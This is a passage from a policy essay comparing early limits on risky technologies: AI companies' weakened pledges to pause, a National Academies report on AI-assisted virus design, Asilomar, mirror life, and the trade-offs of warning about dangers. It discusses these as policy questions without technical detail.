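The promises to stop have held less well. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt training if it could not guarantee adequate protection in advance, reasoning that a pause by one company would achieve little while others carried on. That may be true, but the same reasoning applied when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023. A commitment that companies can rewrite when it puts them at a disadvantage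 gives much less assurance than one that a regulator enforces or that all competitors must keep.

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, concluded that AI tools could help to design toxins and modify existing viruses but could not design a new virus from nothing, mainly because they lacked suitable training data. It therefore proposed that governments monitor the available data and reassess the risk if researchers assembled good datasets linking the genes of viruses to properties such as how easily they spread. A trigger like this comes earlier than one that depends on what the finished tool can do.

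Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. These viruses cannot infect people, and the team had excluded human and animal viruses from the training data, so the result was not the danger the committee had in mind. But it shows how quickly a statement about what AI cannot do may need revising. The committee's commitment is also rather weak, because officials could reassess as it asks and then do nothing.

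| | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit applies to | Named kinds of experiment | Any attempt to make the organism | Models that pass a threshold in tests |
| Who can enforce it | The main funder | Funders, for their own money | Mostly the companies themselves |
| What could relax it | Evidence from contained experiments | Nobody has agreed on this | Better safeguards, or a decision by the company |
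| Result by late 2026 | Relaxed from 1979 without a known outbreak | Untested | Safeguards applied, promises to stop weakened |

Asilomar did best partly because it was the easiest case. A single agency paid for much of the research and could set the rules, and experiments soon showed that the risk was low. The AI companies face strong competition, and their evidence has become more worrying.

### Objections to early limits

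Critics of early limits point first to lost benefits, which can be large but depend on whether the limit delays a benefit or prevents it. If a medicine would save 5,000 lives a year, a two-year pause would lead to 10,000 preventable deaths, and a permanent ban would lead to that many every two years. This favours pauses that end automatically unless somebody renews them. It also favours limits that leave most of the useful work alone, which is why the proposals on mirror life allow mirror molecules. For encryption, the main drawbacks of acting early are the expense and the chance of adopting a method that later fails.

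Evasion is a more serious problem. Restrictions stop the people who obey them, and those people may be the least likely to cause a disaster. Imagine ten groups that could each make a dangerous organism. Nine are careful and each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the tenth is reckless and has a 5% chance. The total risk is about 13%. If the nine obey a ban and the tenth ignores it, the risk falls to 5%, so the ban removes more than half of the danger even though it doesn't stop the reckless group.

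The ban could do better than this, because the tenth group could no longer learn from the others' publications or hire the people they trained. But it could also do worse, since the Soviet programme continued for years despite a treaty banning biological weapons, and the countries that kept the treaty had little idea how large the programme was. A limit on a technology that could be a weapon therefore needs inspection as well as promises, and some research on defence in case both fail.

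The remaining objection is that a warning draws the danger to the attention of people who might exploit it. In a 1999 memo found after the fall of the Taliban, an al-Qaeda leader wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on who could act on it first. Terrorists in 1999 could hope to use anthrax within a few years, but nobody will be able to make a mirror bacterium for at least a decade, and silence would have left some well-meaning scientists working towards one. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that governments lead in explaining the danger openly, with careful analogies and replies prepared for likely misunderstandings.

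Agencies can also warn of a danger without explaining how to exploit it, as US agencies did in December 2026 when they announced the discoveries about encryption. Whitehouse confirmed that a discovery was new and valid but would not name the affected algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Withholding these details gives attackers very little to work with, but a company with hundreds of systems to replace can't tell which to replace first.
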